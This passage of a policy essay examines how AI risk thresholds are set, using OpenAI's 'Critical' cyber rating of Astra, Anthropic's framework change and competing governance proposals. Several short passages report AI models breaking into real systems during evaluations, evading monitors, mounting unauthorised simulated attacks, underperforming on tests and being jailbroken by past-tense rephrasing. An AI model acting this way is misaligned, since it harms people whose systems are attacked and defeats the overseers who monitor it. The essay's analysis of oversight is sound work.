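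Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that governments were slow to regulate and that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. The argument about competition may well be correct, and Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk in exchange. But none of this was evidence that the models were less dangerous than it had thought, and uncertain test results are normally a reason for more caution.

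OpenAI's framework already contained such a provision. If a rival releases a model at one of the two danger levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. California's law does not count other AI models as sources of already available information, whereas OpenAI's provision allows the company to relax its requirements because of a competitor's model.

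Anthropic's change came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and it was very probably a material change that requires a published justification. The law doesn't say what a justification must address, and the justification doesn't need any official's approval. American presidents had to cover three set subjects when they reported on the limit for supercomputers, so auditors could at least identify what was missing. A company that changes its framework is more like a British home secretary replying to the drug advisers.

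### OpenAI's Astra reaches the "Critical" level

In August 2026 OpenAI's evaluations suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the higher of the two levels for cyberattacks in the company's framework. A model at the lower level, "High", removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. A "Critical" model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

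OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached a capability level. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the tests and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI says that the company's leadership makes the final decision. The group therefore resembles the scientific advisory bodies in earlier cases, except that its members work for the company whose product they assess.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones, and Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also watched Astra find previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combine them into working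 attacks.

Outside tests mostly support OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that success on its hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any in the most difficult group. The strongest evidence is in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also rated Critical, broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute thinks the result supports the Critical rating for both models.

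Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the test network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that public users face. That was the right way to test for a dangerous capability, because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do without safeguards, but it makes the result very weak evidence about the risk from the public version.

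### What the framework required, and what OpenAI did

If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI's April 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards also had to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, even if the company never released the model. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

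| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Other OpenAI models break into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, during a cyber evaluation; OpenAI then pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and pauses work on the model that doesn't meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Its largest planned training run is still on hold; it announces that it will revise the framework |
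| 28 August | It restarts the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | It concludes that Astra is Critical and that the safeguards are good enough for release |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 1 December | The AI Security Institute publishes its test |

The threshold had some effect. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) set out stricter isolation for Astra and monitoring of all its work as an agent. The monitoring required extra computation equal to roughly 20% of the computation being monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the company reported substantial costs and delays. At first, it also gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

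However, OpenAI didn't halt all development, and some training and evaluation of Astra continued under the new controls. The two-week pause also followed the Hugging Face break-in, so the rating was not the only reason for it. OpenAI could reply that it was specifying the safeguards as it went and stopped the work that failed to meet them. The framework can be read that way, but someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected more.

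OpenAI was also late to revise its framework. It announced the revision 11 days after it could no longer rule out the Critical level, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023. On 18 November, 11 weeks after the release, OpenAI set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. They include training without an internet connection and a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

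The evidence that Astra was dangerous is considerably better than the evidence that the safeguards were sufficient. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed to refuse about one in 12, though other safeguards may have caught some of these. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model followed security restrictions better than its predecessor, but that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

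In 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the framework wasn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI hadn't specified how certain it needed to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI had defined the Critical level in some detail but left its own leaders to judge what "sufficiently" meant.

State law would have changed little. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI released Astra, so the company had to publish summaries of its risk assessments, but the law gave California no power to stop the release. New York's original ban might not have stopped it either, because it depended on a company's own finding of unreasonable risk, and OpenAI had found the remaining risk acceptable. Even the promise to halt may not have been enforceable, because SB 53 makes a company comply with the framework it publishes under that law, and OpenAI has two documents that might qualify.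 The Frontier Governance Framework, with its borrowed list of crimes, looks more like the one written for regulators.

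## Can evidence alone set a threshold? The arguments and the proposed safeguards

OpenAI's leaders judged for themselves whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Any threshold requires someone to make a judgement like that, and writers on AI rules disagree about who it should be. Some want independent experts to set thresholds from measured risk. Others think setting a threshold always means deciding how much harm is acceptable, and that elected politicians should make that decision. Others distrust the measurements so much that they would stop classifying models and regulate the large companies that build them.

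### The case for experts

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, one of the six studies the Joint Research Centre published, Vanschoren (2025) proposes something close to expert control for the EU. He points out that high capability isn't the same as high risk, since a model with modest scores on general tests may still help someone plan a cyberattack. He would therefore classify models by harmful tendencies as well as general ability.

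Every general-purpose model would first undergo cheap screening tests. Those above a minimum level of capability, and those meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo more expensive tests for particular dangers. A group of experts from several disciplines would set the minimum level and revise it as knowledge improved.

Governor Newsom appealed to a similar idea when he vetoed California's SB 1047. In his veto message, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), he asked whether regulators should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", meaning cost and computation. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of November 2026 by the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, calls for Europe to be able to evaluate AI without relying on the companies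 that make it. A government could follow that advice and still let politicians set the threshold.

Few governments have gone even that far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries without a leading AI developer. In these jurisdictions, almost no body that evaluates AI had the power to act on its findings.

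Experts can follow the technology more closely than a parliament can, and independent experts have no commercial interest in a model. But Vanschoren doesn't say how much harm his expert group should tolerate, and toxicologists and computer scientists have no special authority to decide that.

### Weinberg and the limits of science

The nuclear physicist Weinberg (1972), in *Science and trans-science*, described questions that people can ask of science but that science can't answer. His best-known example is low-level radiation. Assuming the effect was proportional to the dose, experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems, roughly the yearly limit at the time, would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Confirming this directly at the 95% confidence level would take about eight billion mice.

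The probability of a catastrophic reactor accident was similar. Engineers could estimate it at perhaps one in ten million per reactor per year, but they would have to run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years to check the figure. They also couldn't prove that they had thought of every way a reactor might fail.

Weinberg called such questions "trans-scientific", and he included questions of value among them. Even with eight billion mice, scientists couldn't determine whether electricity is worth half a percent more mutations. He thought politicians had to decide when people disagreed about values. A letter in reply, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had confused questions science can never answer with those it can't answer yet. The distinction matters for AI because researchers may eventually measure how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, but they can't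 determine from better measurements alone how much help is acceptable.

Existing thresholds look like the product of such choices. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom's experts wrote after the veto, explains that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold must be set at one point. American officials have chosen different points. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, President Biden's 2023 order used 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. A later Treasury rule banning some investments in Chinese AI used 10²⁵ and 10²⁴, which made it ten times stricter than Biden's order on general models and ten times more lenient on biological ones. Different duties can justify different thresholds, but it's hard to think of a finding about danger that would lower one threshold and raise the other.

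Weinberg wanted scientists to answer every question they could, and to say honestly where their knowledge stopped, before politicians got involved. For factual questions that remained, he favoured formal hearings in which opposing experts face cross-examination. He accepted that public argument could exaggerate remote dangers, but he thought it had also helped make American reactors safer than Soviet ones.

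He also noticed that engineers can make a threshold matter less. By 1972 they could build reactors that emitted a hundredth of the radiation the original rules allowed, so there was little reason to argue over the exact limit. Better safeguards could also make the exact AI threshold matter less, though nobody can yet measure their effect as precisely as engineers can measure radiation.

### The case for regulating companies

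Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid much of this by applying the law to large developers. They begin with OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many leading ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Models of this type do better when they use more computation to answer a question, and a threshold for training compute doesn't count that computation.

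Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Developers use AI to generate training data, restart runs that fail, and may soon sell models that keep learning after release. A law has to specify which of this computation counts, and companies will prefer a definition that keeps them under the threshold. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that if models keep changing, "the model" may no longer be a stable thing to regulate.

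Ball and Ramakrishnan like capability thresholds even less. If finding a dangerous ability brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look. Some risks also don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage safety systems, or hundreds of small models might together do what none could do alone.

They compare AI developers with banks, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A pill, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

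The figure is only an illustration, and it is a proxy too. A company that spends $900 million and builds a model that can help make a weapon would have no duties under it. Companies could also argue about which spending counts as AI research, or move that spending to an affiliate. Still, a regulator can check accounts more easily than whether a model is dangerous, and the list of companies with billion-dollar budgets changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

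### Where they really disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what a threshold is for. If crossing it only requires a company to run tests, the threshold can be rough, because the tests will show whether there was anything to worry about. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main purpose of AI regulation for now is to gather evidence, so a law shouldn't need that evidence before it applies. Vanschoren's cheap screening tests have the same purpose. He differs from them mainly over whether to start with the model or the company, and a law could do both, as California's does.

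If crossing a threshold stops a release, setting it wrongly does much more harm. A threshold that is too low keeps a useful product from millions of people, while one that is too high may allow a weapon to be released. Calling such a threshold technical does not avoid Weinberg's problem.

As a compromise, a parliament could decide how much risk is acceptable and experts could turn that into a test score, but nobody knows which score corresponds to a given level of risk. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no established way to validate developers' decisions about acceptable risk before release. Even if parliament ruled that no model may add more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, experts would have to use their own judgement to choose the score. This seems the best reason for politicians to keep the final decision for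 now, and it will weaken if the measurements improve.

Another proposal is for the industry to write the rules under government supervision. A commentary in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every leading American developer, with appeals to a government agency and then to federal court. Critics fear that companies would control the organisation. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, lists three leading developers that have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. Shared rules would stop one company from doing this alone, but the companies could still agree on lenient rules.

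### What tests can and can't establish

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

The dilemma is worse for some capabilities than for others. A test can give strong evidence that a model can do something. GPT-6 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated network in every completed run, which settled that it could break into a network of that kind with nobody defending it. Failing a test is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability. The testers may have prompted the model badly or lacked the right tools, and experiments have shown that models can underperform on tests. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use.

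Rare failures are also hard to rule out, and the arithmetic is similar to that in Weinberg's mouse example. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and never succeed. They can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow up to about 3,000 successes in a million similar requests. The calculation also assumes that the testers' attempts resemble those of real users, who may be more inventive. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense got around a model's safety training.

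Good test scores don't guarantee that a model will behave well after release. In one study, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make mistakes such as giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as the more reliable versions.

Even if a model can answer laboratory questions at expert level, a person trying to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and some skill, and researchers find it hard to tell how much these obstacles still matter. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That was sensible, but it depended on a decision about who should bear the burden of proof, which test results couldn't settle.

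Vanschoren found that in 2025 tests for cyberattacks were fairly mature, while tests for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. One manipulation test measures whether an AI can talk another AI into sending it money, which is weak evidence of whether it could manipulate people. A rule that listed only well-measured dangers would therefore have been more likely to list cyberattacks than manipulation, regardless of which was worse. Testing itself can also be risky. Schwab and colleagues report that, across ten evaluation runs, the AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people.

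### How the cut-off changes the result

Even after careful measurement, someone has to choose the cut-off. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) show this in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, which addresses the related question of which models are capable enough to count as general-purpose. They divide ability into four areas, such as logical reasoning and comprehension, and grade test questions by how hard people find them. They measure a model's ability in each area as the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, then average the results.

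The choice of cut-off affects which models qualify far more than the method of averaging does. Of the 15 models in Burden and colleagues' table, eight average at least 3.5, four reach 4.0, and only OpenAI's o1 reaches 4.5. They suggest that 4.0 matches people's intuitions and give GPT-4o as an example of a model that qualifies, but its average in their table is 3.90. At a cut-off of 4.0, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 would qualify with a score of 4.13, while Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which scores 3.73, would not.

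The method still has some use because it ranks models in a way that others can check. But the results show that a cut-off chosen to match intuition can exclude the model people had in mind. Burden and colleagues recommend publishing the reasons for a cut-off and recalibrating it regularly.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the law should define systemic risk by the harm and specify separately which models carry the duties. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to capabilities found in the most advanced models. They object that older and smaller models can also cause widespread harm, for example by producing fake nude images. Under their proposal, legislators could still limit the duties to large models, to spare small companies or to make the best use of a small regulator, but they would have to state that policy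 reason openly.

This is a good suggestion because governments could bargain over who does the paperwork without pretending that the bargain changed the danger. But it wouldn't settle where to put the threshold, and it would require amending the Act. Companies might also fear that labelling a risk systemic in the law would eventually lead to duties for them too.

### Review dates and published reasons

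A fixed review date stops officials from putting off a decision indefinitely, and Sweden's case against the Commission showed that a court can enforce a deadline. Vanschoren proposes updating safety tests every six months. But reviews take expert time, and frequent changes make it hard for a company to know which rules will apply to a model it is still training.

The main weakness of a scheduled review is that it can end without a decision, as California's annual review will if the Legislature ignores it. A fixed date also lets lobbyists plan when to press their case. To prevent inaction, the reviewers' figure could take effect unless legislators voted it down, although legislators may not want to give reviewers that much power.

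A duty to publish reasons adds little work and gives outsiders something to check. It works better when the law specifies what the reasons must cover, as American law did for the supercomputer limits. For an AI threshold, the law could require officials to name the finding they reject, say whether they dispute the facts or the acceptable level of risk, and explain what would change their minds.

Officials can avoid this duty by never asking for advice, so the law would also have to make consultation compulsory, which the AI Act does not do. Even then, a government could publish careful reasons for a decision it had made on other grounds.

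### Rebuttals and entries that expire

The EU already lets a company argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. This rebuttal corrects some of the errors caused by using a proxy and can produce useful evidence, because the company has to explain what its model can't do. It also takes time and suits companies with large legal teams.

A rebuttal requires showing that a model lacks an ability, which is what tests do worst. Regulators would never accept a rebuttal if they demanded certainty, but if they accepted ordinary test scores, a model that underperformed could mislead them. Independent testers with full access to the model would help, and so would publishing each successful rebuttal so that rivals and researchers could challenge it. Rebuttals also do nothing about dangerous models below the threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that some developers will stop training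 just short of it, leaving their models more prone to error.

Provisional listing would cover dangers that experts suspect but can't yet demonstrate. A regulator could list a capability for, say, two years, and the entry would then lapse unless new evidence supported it. Companies might accept a temporary duty more readily than a permanent one, and a mistaken entry would expire without another political fight.

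Suppose an entry on the list expired after two years unless evidence supported renewing it. Companies hold much of that evidence and would benefit if the entry lapsed, so they would have a strong incentive to study the danger slowly. The law could require them to run agreed tests during the two years and extend the entry automatically if they didn't. Expiry also works poorly for rare catastrophes. Two years without a disaster is weak evidence about an event that might happen once in fifty years, so the evidence for renewal would have to include tests and near misses as well as disasters.

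### A threshold that moves by itself

Indexing the threshold would remove the need for a new decision every time models grew. The law could set it at a tenth of the largest known training run, for instance. In an invented example, company A has trained a model with 10 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sells a smaller one that took 2 × 10²⁶. B's model took 5 × 10²⁶, C's took 3 × 10²⁶ and D's took 0.8 × 10²⁶. The threshold is then 1 × 10²⁶, which covers every company except D.

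| What A reports as its largest run | Threshold | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10²⁶, an honest count | 1 × 10²⁶ | Both of A's, B's and C's |
| 6 × 10²⁶, leaving out failed runs and computation used to make training data | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | All five |
| 40 × 10²⁶, for a new model | 4 × 10²⁶ | A's new model, A's older large model and B's |

A's largest model is always covered, since it can't be smaller than a tenth of itself, but A's count also affects which other models are covered. If A counts less, the law also covers D, a small rival that then has the same duties as a much larger company. If A counts more, its own smaller model and C's are exempt, so C would welcome an exaggerated count from A.

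A is unlikely to waste computation just to move the threshold, because at Clark's early-2024 estimate of about $104 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, the extra 30 × 10²⁶ in the last row would cost about $3 billion. Changing how it counts computation would cost almost nothing. A could also choose when to reveal a large model that it used only internally, because the rule depends on the largest *known* run.

The law could reduce A's influence by basing the threshold on the third-largest developer's biggest run instead. A third of C's 3 × 10²⁶ gives the same threshold of 1 × 10²⁶, and A's new model wouldn't change it. But C could now bring D under the law by reporting only 2.1 × 10²⁶, which would lower the threshold to 0.7 × 10²⁶. Audited figures and a standard counting method would help more than a more sophisticated formula.

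Even with honest reporting, a model can leave the tier without changing, as C's does in the last row. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem" in the AI Act's existing definition, which also compares models with the most advanced ones. Indexing makes sense if the aim is to give a small regulator a manageable number of leading models. If the aim is to catch any model that can help with a weapon, the law also needs a capability threshold that doesn't rise when someone trains a bigger model.

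### Lobbying registers

A public register of lobbying contacts would show who met the officials or experts responsible for a threshold, when, and on what subject. Researchers could then check whether the threshold changed soon after a series of meetings, which is hard to do for the EU's Code of Practice. Officials would have to keep records. Some companies might also become less willing to share sensitive safety information, so the register would need to keep technical details confidential.

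A register of meetings doesn't show what anyone said, and people can stay off it by phoning or by going through an industry association. A meeting just before a change doesn't prove influence either, because companies ask for meetings when they expect a change. Registers would be more useful if they included the written proposals that officials received.

They should also cover governments. An ordinary lobbying register might have recorded Mistral's meetings about the compute threshold but not the French government's request to revise it.
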